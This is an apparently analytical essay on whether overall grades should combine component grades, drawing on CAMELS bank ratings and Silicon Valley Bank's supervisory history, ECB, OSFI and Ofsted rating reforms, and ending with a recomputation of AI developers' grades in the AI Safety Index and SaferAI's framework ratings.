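An overall grade is sound to the extent that its component grades bear on the same outcome, strengths in one really offset weaknesses in another, the relation between them is stable, and the overall grade serves one decision. Bank ratings meet the first condition fairly well, since their components bear on bank failure, but they do worse on the other three.

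Measuring components by their effect on one outcome gives them a shared unit. Prices do the same for national income, which is why statisticians can add cars to haircuts. For indices without prices, Ravallion suggests regressing the outcome on the components and taking the weights from the result. Bank supervisors have data on thousands of banks and decades of failures, and the FDIC's premium formula already relies partly on such a model. Capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and market risk all affect a bank's chance of failing. Parts of the Management grade are less closely tied to failure, because a bank can break consumer law for years and stay solvent.

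Supervision itself also distorts the data. When examiners give a bank a 5 for capital and force it to raise new money, the bank may survive, and a regression will then understate the risk that the grade indicated. The weights would be too low for the problems that supervisors handle best.

Strength in one component can sometimes make up for weakness in another. Capital absorbs losses on bad loans, for example, and good earnings rebuild capital. But some weaknesses make each other worse. A weighted sum formally requires that the trade-off between two components not depend on the level of a third, a condition the OECD handbook calls preference independence. The handbook's counterexample is air pollution, where several acidifying substances together harm plants more than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, a fall in the value of a bank's bonds does limited damage if depositors stay,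 because the bank can hold the bonds until they are repaid, and withdrawals do limited damage if the bank can sell its bonds at full value. Silicon Valley Bank had both problems at once in 2023. A weighted sum would understate the danger because it would only add a moderate penalty for market risk to a moderate penalty for liquidity.

A formula fitted to one crisis may mislead in the next. Bad property loans ruined many banks after 2008, so a model fitted to those failures would have given asset quality a lot of weight. Interest rates and nervous depositors mattered more in 2023. Refitting the model helps only after enough banks have failed in the new way. The correlation that the FFIEC found between composite and component ratings also varied over time. This concerns how examiners weighed the components, not how banks failed, but a formula fitted to past composites would still have different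 weights depending on the years used.

The last condition is the one bank ratings meet least well. Supervisors use the same composite to set the interval between examinations, restrict expansion, help price insurance and track the industry. These uses call for different weights. Insurance pricing depends on how likely a bank is to fail and how much the failure would cost, while a decision about an acquisition depends more on whether managers can run a larger company.

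Ravallion illustrates the general argument with a government that can offer a district either cash or better services. Some districts have low incomes and good services, and others the reverse. A government that allocates both by a combined poverty index will send some cash to places that need clinics, so it should use the income measure for cash and the services measure for services. A supervisor deciding whether to send liquidity specialists or credit specialists to a bank likewise needs the component ratings. To price insurance, however, the FDIC needs a single rate for each bank, and it has built a separate score for that purpose.

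## What the record shows about overall scores and separate grades

A supervisory grade is of little use if it doesn't help identify the banks that later get into trouble. Economists with access to confidential ratings have studied for decades whether grades do this, but they have mostly looked at the CAMELS composite. There is much less evidence on the separate grades.

### How well the composite predicts failure

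Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, matched more than 200,000 examinations from 2000 to 2023 with the accounts of about 10,000 US commercial banks, around 550 of which failed. Shortly before a bank failed, examiners usually knew it was in trouble. In the year before failure, 70 per cent of failing banks had a composite of 5, and only 7 per cent had a 1 or a 2. A bank with a 5 had a 30 per cent chance of failing within three years, compared with 6 per cent for a 4 and almost zero for a 1 or a 2.

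The composite gave much less warning earlier on. Over the five years before failure, 52 per cent of the ratings were still a 1 or a 2.

Correia and colleagues also compared the composite with figures from banks' public accounts. They measured how well each model predicted failure by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failing bank than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The results below come from models that use only data available at the time of each prediction.

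| Predictor | Failure within one year | Failure in two to three years | Failure in four to five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELS composite | 0.960 | 0.762 | 0.656 |
| Income and reliance on costly funding | 0.933 | 0.808 | 0.723 |
| Loan growth | 0.722 | 0.671 | 0.738 |
| Income, funding and loan growth | 0.936 | 0.832 | 0.778 |
| All of these and the composite | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.790 |

The composite predicts failure better than the accounting figures up to a year ahead, but worse over longer horizons. Adding it to the full set of accounting figures improves the predictions at every horizon, so examiners contribute information that the accounts lack. The FFIEC cites this study in its 2026 proposal as evidence that ratings have been more informative about failure than balance sheet figures alone, but that is true only up to a year ahead.

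Even an AUC of 0.96 allows many false alarms, because failures are rare. In this study, about 29 of every 10,000 quarterly observations came within a year of a failure. A cut-off that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would flag about 26 observations correctly and 500 wrongly. Such a flag is good enough for deciding where to send examiners, but it is weak evidence for restricting any particular bank.

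Supervisors' own actions also complicate the comparison between ratings and accounts. They decide when to close a bank, so a rating of 5 partly predicts their own decision. They also influence the accounts. A bank within a year of failure has a 30 per cent chance of revising its reported equity downwards after an examination. In a revised version of the paper, Correia and colleagues emphasise that closures typically rest on hard information about a bank's equity, which supervision helps to produce. Without examiners, the accounts might predict failure less well.

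### How quickly a rating goes stale

Banks report their accounts every quarter, much more often than examiners visit. Cole and Gunther, in *A CAMEL rating's shelf life*, compared ratings with a monitoring system based on public accounting data. If examiners had not visited a bank for more than two quarters, the monitoring system usually predicted its survival better than its rating did. For about two-thirds of an 18-month examination cycle, then, a bank's rating is usually the less accurate predictor.

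The age of the ratings alone doesn't explain why the composite predicts poorly several years ahead. Correia and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at examination dates, when ratings are fresh. A more likely cause is that examiners were slow to treat rapid loan growth as a danger. The banks whose loans grew fastest were the most likely to fail within five years, yet their ratings were only slightly worse than those of other banks. From 2000 to 2007, as credit grew rapidly across the industry, the share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed historically low.

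*Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 1998) covers large bank holding companies, which the Federal Reserve then graded under BOPEC. Supervisors were less accurate overall than the bond and stock markets at predicting changes in a company's performance, though they may have done better when an inspection was recent. The FFIEC draws a different lesson from this work, that clear ratings help managers understand their institution's true condition. Most small banks have no traded bonds, and many have no traded shares, so their supervisors can't compare their own assessments with investors' in the same way.

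Fresh ratings contain private information, because examiners visiting a bank see details of problem loans that outsiders can't. The San Francisco Fed's *Using CAMELS Ratings to Monitor Bank Conditions* reports a general consensus in earlier research that this information helps supervisors monitor banks. According to the conference summary in Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute's *Supervision Matters* (2026), more recent work by Beyhaghi, Chae, Curti and Gerlach finds that ratings reflect public data but that examiners add their own insight, especially when they work on site or close to the bank.

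Tomy (2026), in *Supervising Failing Banks & Bank Supervision as Information Production*, asks how much discretion examiners exercise and what effects it has. State-chartered banks that alternate between state and federal examiners provide some evidence, because federal examiners tend to be stricter. Correia and colleagues found that banks with a federally led examination early in the 2008 crisis had composites about a quarter of a grade worse, on average, between late 2008 and 2013, and were 9 percentage points more likely to have a composite of 3 or worse. A bank's rating therefore depends partly on who examines it, and dropping the composite would not remove that effect from the components.

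### Whether the composite adds anything to its components

A composite can predict failure well without containing any information beyond the six components. Correia and colleagues used only the composite in their regressions, so the information it adds beyond the accounts could come entirely from the components. A proper test would put the composite and all six components into one model and check whether the composite still improved the predictions. If it did, examiners would be using facts from outside the components, or weighing the components better than a formula could.

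Just before a bank fails, a composite rating of 5 may add little for a supervisor who can already see a 5 for capital, because closure decisions depend heavily on equity, which the capital rating covers. In the five years before failure, the ratings for capital, asset quality and earnings worsened most often, and liquidity followed somewhat more slowly. The composite could be more useful in less obvious cases, where the components disagree.

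In *CAMELS Ratings and Their Information Content*, a study for the OCC covering 1984 to 2020, Gaul and Jones (2021) found that both the composite and the Management rating had significant predictive power for banks' later performance and risk. This is evidence against the complaint that the Management rating is only an examiner's opinion with no bearing on results. But it doesn't establish whether the Management rating predicts anything that the financial components don't, because financial weakness tends to lower the Management rating too.

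Gaul and Jones also found that when the share of banks with high-risk composite ratings rises, bank lending falls substantially and unemployment increases in the following quarters.

### Management as an early warning

Bankers object to Management more than to any other component. The American Bankers Association told the agencies that banks of all sizes consider it arbitrary and "highly subjective" (ABA Banking Journal, 2020). The Bank Policy Institute's *Shifting Sands in Supervision* argues that subjective factors skew CAMELS ratings. *Subjective Assessment of Managerial Performance and Decisionmaking in Banking* (2022), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives community service and the nature of working relationships as examples of subjective factors.

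Clifford Rossi takes the opposite view in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (2026), arguing that reducing scrutiny of management quality would cause supervisors to miss clear signs of future problems. The argument depends on timing, because poor managers can make bad loans for years while the bank reports good profits. The losses reach earnings and capital only when borrowers stop paying, so a supervisor who waits for the financial ratings to worsen has less time to act.

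The agencies reply that ratings should reflect material financial risk, not paperwork problems that pose no such risk. American Banker's *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management* suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. Examiners would judge managers on observable patterns of behaviour, compare those patterns over time and with similar banks, and show how the behaviour could credibly lead to material harm. A weakness could then affect the rating before it caused a loss.

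The figures from Correia and colleagues pose a problem for both sides. From 1997, examiners gave Management special consideration in every composite, yet the composite predicted failure poorly four to five years ahead. If Management does give a strong early warning, the composite didn't reflect much of it. But the best single predictor that far ahead was loan growth, and a fast-growing bank often looks healthy, so a rating based mainly on visible financial damage would probably miss the danger too.

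Researchers could settle the dispute more directly by taking banks whose five financial components were all satisfactory and comparing how those rated 3 for Management later fared against those rated 2. If the banks rated 3 failed or lost money more often, Rossi would be right that the Management rating gives a warning that the financial components don't. The agencies already hold the ratings needed for this test.

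### Silicon Valley Bank under both systems

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology companies and held their deposits. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank's parent announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. On 10 March they asked for another $100 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank.

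The Federal Reserve released SVB's confidential grades because it judged that the public interest outweighed the need for secrecy, as it explains in *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials*. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, lists the grades by date. SVB's parent company moved from the RFI rating system to the LFI system in 2021, after its assets passed $100 billion.

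| Grades issued | Bank (CAMELS) | Parent company |
|---|---|---|
| March and April 2019 | Composite 2; liquidity 1; other components 2 | RFI: 2 for the composite and every component |
| April and May 2020 | No change | No change |
| May and July 2021 | No change | No change |
| 17 August 2022 | Composite 3; Management 3; other components 2 | LFI: capital, Broadly Meets; liquidity, Conditionally Meets; governance and controls, Deficient-1 |
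| 11 October 2022 | None | LFI: capital, Broadly Meets again |
| Planned for early 2023 | Sensitivity to market risk 3 | LFI: governance and controls, Deficient-1 again |

SVB had a composite rating of 2, or satisfactory, until August 2022, when examiners lowered it to 3, less than seven months before the bank failed. Correia and colleagues give the earlier rating of 2, and people often say that SVB failed with a satisfactory rating. Even the 3 was mild for a bank about to collapse. A 3 is defined as a rating at which failure is unlikely, and 87 per cent of failing banks had a 4 or a 5 in their last year.

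In August, the examiners used their judgment to give SVB a composite rating of 3, although an average using the FDIC's weights would still have rounded to 2. Management was the only component rated worse than 2, and the weighted average rose from 1.90 to 2.25. The bank's leaders therefore received one clear message that its overall condition was no longer satisfactory. But anyone who saw only the composite would not have known whether the cause was bad loans, thin capital or poor management.

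The LFI grades gave a fuller warning about liquidity than the bank's rating did. On the day that examiners rated the bank's liquidity a 2, or satisfactory, the parent received a Conditionally Meets for liquidity, the grade for a material weakness. That grade reflected faults that examiners had found the previous November in the parent's stress tests and its plans for emergency funding.

The LFI profile was worse at showing the danger in the bonds because it has no component for market risk. Federal Reserve records show 31 open findings at SVB and its parent when the bank failed, 20 of them under governance and controls. Those 20 include the only finding about interest-rate models, along with findings on computer access and outside suppliers. CAMELS has a separate component for market risk, but SVB's rating on that component was still 2 when the bank failed.

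Neither capital grade reflected SVB's unrealised losses on bonds. By the third quarter of 2022 these equalled 110 per cent of its capital, according to a staff presentation that the Federal Reserve OIG describes. On 11 October the parent still received another Broadly Meets for capital. The review behind that grade concentrated on the internal audit of capital planning and on how firms projected loan losses, which had little to do with the bonds.

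Both designs led to the same legal outcome. In September 2022 the Federal Reserve told SVB and its parent that neither was well managed, citing the parent's Deficient-1 and the bank's two grades of 3. The restrictions that followed applied to activities such as buying other financial companies, but did not require the bank to sell its bonds or find more stable deposits.

### Why the grades came late

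Examiners had seen many of SVB's weaknesses long before they lowered its ratings. In 2019 they ordered the bank to improve its liquidity management and noted that its deposits came from a narrow group of customers, but they gave Liquidity a 1 because the bank had ample cash. In early 2021 they found serious faults in the bank's information technology and considered giving Management a 3, but decided against it.

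A new team took over later that year. It proposed a lower liquidity rating and discussed downgrading Management, along with the parent's governance and controls. Federal Reserve officials delayed the ratings by six months to collect more evidence, partly because another team had issued satisfactory grades only four months earlier. The ratings came out more than 11 months after the examination began in September 2021, and by then the bank had removed its protection against rising interest rates.

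The same thing happened with market risk. In November 2022 examiners proposed lowering that component to 3, but they planned to tell the bank in the first quarter of 2023, and the bank failed before they did. At a January meeting, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, staff said the liquidity rating could go up or down depending on future deposit outflows. A liquidity rating should warn of a run, but this one would have changed only after depositors had begun withdrawing their money. The Federal Reserve OIG adds that staff don't appear to have considered that about 94 per cent of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit.

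The delay was mostly not caused by the design of either rating system. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on firms and to meet a higher standard of proof. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* also describes a policy change that encouraged a less assertive approach. The grades given to the supervisors themselves were no more reliable. In 2022, Federal Reserve staff in Washington rated San Francisco's supervision of large firms "Strong" and praised the team responsible for SVB.

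No way of combining grades could have corrected these errors. A composite based on a mistaken 2 for market risk is unreliable, and so is a profile that includes a mistaken Broadly Meets for capital. An examiner setting a composite could in principle have noticed that large bond losses and nervous depositors made each other more dangerous. But the same staff set both the components and the composite, and they had not yet treated either problem as severe.

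SVB also provides evidence for both sides of the Management debate. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed "a textbook case of mismanagement", and Management was the first CAMELS component to fall below satisfactory, which supports Rossi. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners had drifted into something like management consulting and neglected the core financial risks. The long list of governance findings, with only one about interest-rate models, supports the witness's argument.

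The agencies' proposed threshold of material financial risk might have made it harder to downgrade Management in August, because examiners had rated all five financial components satisfactory. But a bank with such large bond losses clearly had a material financial risk, and examiners who looked seriously for one should have found it. The Federal Reserve OIG recommended that examiners of large firms consider both forward-looking risks and financial indicators. That seems a better lesson from SVB than choosing between them.

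### No direct comparison

No published study appears to compare the two designs directly. The LFI system is too new for a statistical test like the one on CAMELS, and too few of the firms it covers have failed. SVB's grades can't replace such a test because they cover only one case, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco helped assign both sets, so a mistake in one was likely to appear in the other.

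The Federal Reserve could run a better test by asking examiners to record an unofficial composite beside the three LFI grades, without telling the firms or using it in decisions. After several years, researchers could check whether the composite or the three separate grades better predicted losses and emergency repairs. Those outcomes are less clear-cut than failure, but they happen often enough to study.

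## Other inspectors that kept or dropped the overall grade

The European Central Bank (ECB) and Canada's bank supervisor have revised their rating systems in recent years and kept an overall score. England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, dropped its overall grade in 2024. Ofsted publishes its grades, while the two bank supervisors, like the American agencies, keep each institution's grades confidential.

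### An average that supervisors can adjust

The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, 114 groups at the end of 2024. It assesses them every year through the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), which scores four elements: business model, internal governance and risk management, capital, and liquidity. The scale runs from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). Supervisors can add a plus or a minus to a 2 or a 3, so there are eight possible scores.

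The ECB calculates a bank's overall score as a simple average of its four element scores, and the team that supervises the bank then adjusts it, according to Bobeică and Oprică's *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*. The ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025* (2025) calls this "constrained judgement". The team can consider what it knows about the bank, comparisons with similar banks and the state of the economy, but it has to stay within a set range and document its reasons. This is close to what the research on clinical and statistical prediction suggests, which is to calculate a score first and then allow recorded exceptions.

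Under a 2015 rule, supervisors could use their judgment to improve the score by one notch or worsen it by two. Because there were only four grades, a bank with an average of 2 could end up with anything from 1 to 4. The ECB added the plus and minus signs to the overall score in 2016, so a notch may now be a smaller step.

CAMELS ties the composite to the worst component, whereas the ECB ties it to the average. For example, a bank with a 4 for governance and a 1 for everything else would average 1.75, and the ECB's team would have to override that figure to give a worse score. A soft limit like the one in CAMELS would normally keep the overall score at 3 or worse.

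### How supervisors use their judgment

Bobeică and Oprică used confidential scores from 2016 to 2024. They split each change in a bank's overall score into the part that came from the average and the part that came from judgment. Judgment accounted for 41 per cent of the change in upgrades and 47 per cent in downgrades.

They also estimated how judgment responds when one score worsens by a point. Adding their estimates to the original weights gives the approximate influence of each score on the overall result:

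| Score | Weight in the average | Effect of judgment | Resulting influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business model | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| Governance | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| Capital | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| Liquidity | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.07 |
| Credit risk | None directly | +0.11 | 0.11 |

Judgment reduces the effect of every element, which makes the overall score steadier than the average. Some of this steadiness may just be rounding. A one-point change in one element moves the average by a quarter of a point, but the smallest step in the overall score is about a third of a point, so rounding alone can hide a small change.

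Credit risk, the danger that borrowers won't repay, already feeds into the capital score, but supervisors also count it directly. Between 2021 and 2024 they did this mainly when they downgraded a bank. Bobeică and Oprică suggest that supervisors wanted to stop improvements elsewhere from hiding worse loans. This double counting has a purpose, because it limits how much strengths in one area can offset weaknesses in another.

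The low influence of liquidity is more worrying. Bobeică and Oprică attribute it to the ample liquidity central banks provided during the period. An approach suited to those years could give too little warning of a sudden run like the one at Silicon Valley Bank.

Factors common to all banks explain only 20 to 30 per cent of the changes in judgment. The rest is specific to individual banks and could reflect either what supervisors know about a bank or inconsistency between teams. The study can't separate the two. Bobeică and Oprică see it as a reason for a separate internal function to check the scores.

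### One decision that relies less on the overall score

The ECB can require a bank to hold more capital than the general minimum. Until 2020 it based this extra requirement on the overall score, though not by formula. In 2021 it began breaking the requirement down by type of risk. The ECB says the factors behind the overall assessment don't all equally affect how much capital a bank needs. A bank with an ineffective board, for example, may need better directors more than it needs more capital.

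In 2026 the ECB went further, applying a method that links the requirement more directly to particular risks. Libnanews' *Banks* (2026) reports that the new method should also avoid counting risks that the general rules already cover. The ECB still issues an overall score, and the review helps determine how often and how closely it examines each bank.

The 2026 results show how little an overall score can reveal. The average stayed at 2.5, and 86 per cent of the 108 banks reviewed kept their 2025 score, according to Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*. But 92 per cent had shortcomings in cybersecurity, in managing outside suppliers and in controls on information technology. Because nearly every bank had this kind of weakness, it did little to separate good overall scores from bad ones.

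### Canada's eight levels

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's banks, insurers and federally regulated pension plans. In April 2024 it replaced a four-level rating with an Overall Risk Rating from 1 (lowest risk) to 8. Four categories sit beneath the overall rating: business risk, financial resilience, operational resilience and risk governance. According to Mondaq's *OSFI provides additional details about its new supervisory framework effective April 2024*, larger institutions also receive a rating in each category.

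When it released the framework, OSFI (2024) explained that it wanted more levels so that institutions would learn sooner when its view of them changed. On a scale with few levels, a bank can weaken considerably before its grade changes.

The extra levels are useful mainly because they let OSFI lower a bank's rating before formal intervention begins. Wealth Professional's *OSFI sharpens escalation playbook for Canadian banks and wealth arms* describes how the eight ratings correspond to five stages of intervention. Ratings of 1 to 4 all fall within Stage 0, "Normal", and each of the four higher stages has one rating. A bank can drop from 2 to 4 and get a clear warning without entering formal intervention. Under CAMELS, a drop from 2 to 3 brings the warning and the legal consequences at the same time. OSFI's scale partly separates the two, though Mondaq notes that OSFI also expected intervention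 stages to change more often than before.

A finer scale only helps if supervisors can tell neighbouring levels apart. The Federal Reserve's examiners had rarely used the extreme grades, and it moved to a shorter scale in 2018. OSFI tries to keep its ratings consistent by starting from metrics based on institutions' regulatory returns. It held no public consultation on the framework but planned to review it after introducing it. The review could check whether the new ratings worsened before problems became serious, or whether supervisors mostly moved institutions back and forth between neighbouring levels.

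In its published explanations, OSFI concentrates on the number of levels and says little about why it has an overall rating at all. Judging by how the rating is used, OSFI may have kept it because it represents one thing, the risk to an institution's viability, and corresponds to an intervention stage. With only four category ratings, OSFI would have needed a rule for choosing the stage, as the Federal Reserve did for its "well managed" test.

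OSFI also leaves an institution's size and complexity out of the overall risk rating. OSFI's *Supervisory Framework Renewal* (2023) describes a separate Tier rating for them, which takes account of how the institution's failure might spread to others. The Tier and the overall rating together determine how intensively OSFI supervises an institution, so a large, sound bank can receive close attention without a bad risk rating. If OSFI combined the two into one number, that bank might look the same as a small one close to failure.

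### Why England dropped the headline grade

Until September 2024, Ofsted gave every state school it fully inspected one of four overall grades: Outstanding, Good, Requires Improvement or Inadequate. It also graded several areas separately.

The case of Caversham Primary School in Reading did more than any other to discredit the overall grade. In November 2022 inspectors graded the school Good in every area except leadership and management, which they graded Inadequate because of failings in safeguarding (protecting children from harm). They graded the school Inadequate overall. The headteacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life in January 2023, before Ofsted published the report, and a coroner later found that the inspection had contributed to her death.

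A school's lowest component grade had set its headline grade. This was a reasonable rule, because good teaching doesn't make up for a failure to keep children safe. But the public read the headline grade as a description of the whole school, so a rule suitable for deciding which schools need urgent help could still produce a misleading label.

In spring 2024 Ofsted ran a large public consultation called the Big Listen. Only a minority of the parents and education professionals who responded supported single-word judgments. On 2 September the Department for Education abolished the headline grade for state schools with immediate effect, calling it reductive and saying it did not give a fair and accurate picture. For the next year parents saw only the grades for separate areas. In early 2025 Ofsted consulted on a design for report cards, and it then reduced the number of graded areas.

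Ofsted's report cards began on 10 November 2025 (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?*). Inspectors grade six core areas: inclusion; curriculum and teaching; achievement; attendance and behaviour; personal development and well-being; and leadership and governance. The five grades, from lowest to highest, are "urgent improvement", "needs attention", "expected standard", "strong standard" and "exceptional". Inspectors judge safeguarding separately, as met or not met.

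### What triggers intervention now

An overall grade of Inadequate used to go with one of two legal categories, and those categories have outlasted the grade. The Education Act 2005 defines them:

- A school requires **special measures** if it fails to give pupils an acceptable standard of education and its leaders haven't shown that they can improve it.
- A school requires **significant improvement** if it doesn't meet that description but performs significantly less well than it reasonably could.

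Inspectors consider these categories when they grade an area "urgent improvement" or find that a school has not met safeguarding standards. The government can then step in, sometimes by moving the school to a new academy trust, the kind of charity that runs many English state schools.

Ofsted has therefore removed the overall grade for most schools, but it still publishes an overall verdict on the worst ones. The definition of special measures resembles the CAMELS definitions because it depends on both how serious a problem is and whether leaders can fix it.

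### The first year of report cards

Separate grades have made some patterns easier to see. In its annual report for 2025/26, Ofsted found that 41 per cent of secondary schools inspected in the North West were below the expected standard for achievement, more than three times the rate in London. In the North East, Yorkshire and Humber, nearly one school in four was below the expected standard for curriculum and teaching. Unlike a count of Inadequate schools, these figures could help a government decide what kind of help to send to each region.

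Separate grades may add little detail for an individual school. The education magazine Tes reported in *Revealed* (2026) that only 5 per cent of schools received grades showing both strengths and weaknesses, although ministers had promised a "nuanced and granular" picture. In FE News' *From Here to Maturity?*, a commentator similarly complains that the areas graded in colleges depend on each other so heavily that most reports show clusters of one colour.

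The figure from Tes understates the variety somewhat, because a school can be strong in two areas and at the expected standard in four without having any weakness. Still, the grades may cluster because good schools tend to be good at everything, or because an inspector's general impression affects every grade. Having two inspectors grade different areas independently would help to distinguish these explanations. The ECB's four element scores have correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.6, so they overlap less than the complaints about Ofsted suggest school grades do.

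The old headline grade was not very informative either. The same commentator says that more than 70 per cent of colleges and other providers received the same grade, so a college near the bottom of the performance range usually got the same result as one near the top.

Evidence on pressure is mixed. In a survey by IFF Research for Ofsted, 81 per cent of inspected providers said their report card accurately described what it was like to be a learner there. But 4 in 10 said the inspection had harmed their own or their staff's mental wellbeing "a fair amount" or "a lot", and in schools nearly half did. We would need a comparable figure for the old system to tell whether dropping the headline grade reduced the strain. The respondents were also people Ofsted inspects, and parents might judge the cards differently.

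In *What you need to know from Ofsted's annual report*, Chantler-Hicks (2026) reports that schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to receive low grades for achievement and for attendance and behaviour. The education secretary, Lucy Powell, wants inspections to recognise context and inclusion differently. Chantler-Hicks also reports that, as of December 2026, further changes were due soon. The first version of the report card may therefore not last long.

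### When the public reads the grades

A parent may have only an evening to compare six schools, while a bank's directors have professional advisers and a strong reason to read every component rating. The FE News commentator welcomed the end of the headline grade but calls it "the only thing most people wanted to know". He also objects that the new cards let colleges decide how to present their own results.

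Anyone can combine published grades into an overall score. Suppose a property website codes Ofsted's grades from 1 for "urgent improvement" to 5 for "exceptional". A school with three areas at "strong standard", two at "expected standard" and one at "needs attention" would average 3.33. A school at the expected standard in all six would average 3.00 and rank lower. A local newspaper that listed schools with any area below the expected standard would include the first school but not the second, making the first look worse. Neither the website nor the newspaper would have to justify its weights or check whether the weak area mattered to most families.

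Keeping bank grades confidential mostly prevents this, but not entirely. The ECB publishes the extra capital requirement it sets for each bank, and Bobeică and Oprică report that this figure was strongly correlated with the secret overall score in the years when the ECB based the requirement on that score. Investors could therefore use the requirement as a fairly good substitute for the score in those years.

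Publication also increases the harm a crude composite can do. A bank with a composite of 3 faces restrictions, but the public isn't told its grade, whereas a headteacher whose school was called Inadequate faced public humiliation as well as the legal consequences. So publishing grades strengthens the argument against a single label while also increasing the demand for one. Public grades for AI developers would create the same conflict.

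An inspector can reduce the conflict by publishing, alongside the separate grades, a rule for which combinations lead to intervention. Readers who want one answer then get one, but only on a question that the inspector has evidence to settle. Ofsted's legal categories do this for the weakest schools. They don't help a parent choose between two schools that both meet or exceed the expected standard, and for that choice the best way to combine the grades into one score depends on the child.

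## How AI developers are graded now

No public supervisor appears to grade AI developers yet. Non-profit groups and university researchers publish grades, but they have no legal power over the companies. The three most detailed sets of grades are the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks and the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Each includes an overall score calculated by formula.

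### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. It publishes its index twice a year. The summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** covers how well a company tests its leading models for dangerous capabilities, and whether it lets outsiders test them.
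- **Current harms** covers the models' results on safety benchmarks, along with safeguards, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** covers the company's published policy for managing severe risks.
- **Existential safety** covers its plans and research for controlling future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** covers its legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
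- **Information sharing** covers disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and positions on regulation.

Seven outside experts assign the grades, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each expert grades only the domains that match their expertise, and decides how much each indicator counts. The institute keeps individual grades confidential. It converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale (A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F) and averages twice:

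domain score = mean of the reviewers' grades for that domain

overall score = mean of the six domain scores

The index therefore uses judgment to grade each domain and a formula to combine the grades. Research on expert prediction supports this approach. But nobody can adjust the overall score for a fact that the average misses, whereas an examiner can adjust a CAMELS composite.

### Recomputing one company's grade

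Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the highest overall score. Its grades from the last two editions are below. The earlier grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer grade as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | C+ | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B- | 2.7 |
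| Existential safety | D | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B- | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | A- | B+ | 3.3 |
| **Published overall score** | **2.67 (C+)** | **2.66 (C+)** | |

The mean of the summer letters is:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The published score is a little higher because the letters appear to round down. Each score gets the highest letter whose value it reaches, so a domain score of 2.6 appears as a C+ and counts as only 2.3 in the calculation above. Rounding down also explains why OpenAI went from a C+ to a C when its overall score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. Anthropic gets a C+ on either score. Under a worst-component rule, it would get a D+, three steps lower.

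Four of Anthropic's six domain grades rose between the two editions and the other two fell, but its overall score moved by only 0.01. Anyone who followed only the overall grade would have missed the drop in its risk assessment grade from B to C+. Some of these changes may come from changes in the grading, since the panel gained a member and the institute added two indicators to the current harms domain.

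Applying the worst-component rule to all nine companies gives these results:

| Company | Published score | Published grade | Worst domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

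Existential safety is every company's worst domain or tied for worst. Under a worst-component rule, it would therefore determine all nine overall grades, and the other five domains would not count. Six companies, including Meta and Mistral, would get an F, which would hide the large gap between those two. Taking the mean can instead hide a failing grade. Meta gets a D+ overall even though the reviewers failed it on existential safety.

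Equal weighting also means that a gain of one grade point in information sharing cancels a loss of one point in existential safety, a trade-off the reviewers may not have intended. Developers can satisfy some of the information-sharing indicators fairly easily, for example by signing a voluntary code or answering the institute's own survey.

The survey could also lead to double counting, because a company that ignores it does badly on one indicator and leaves the reviewers with less evidence in other domains. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and these four have the lowest scores. Readers cannot tell from the grades whether these companies do less about safety or disclose less of what they do.

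### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only the safety framework that a company publishes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, where 0 means that the framework doesn't mention the subject.

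The criteria fall under four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification means finding the dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation means deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

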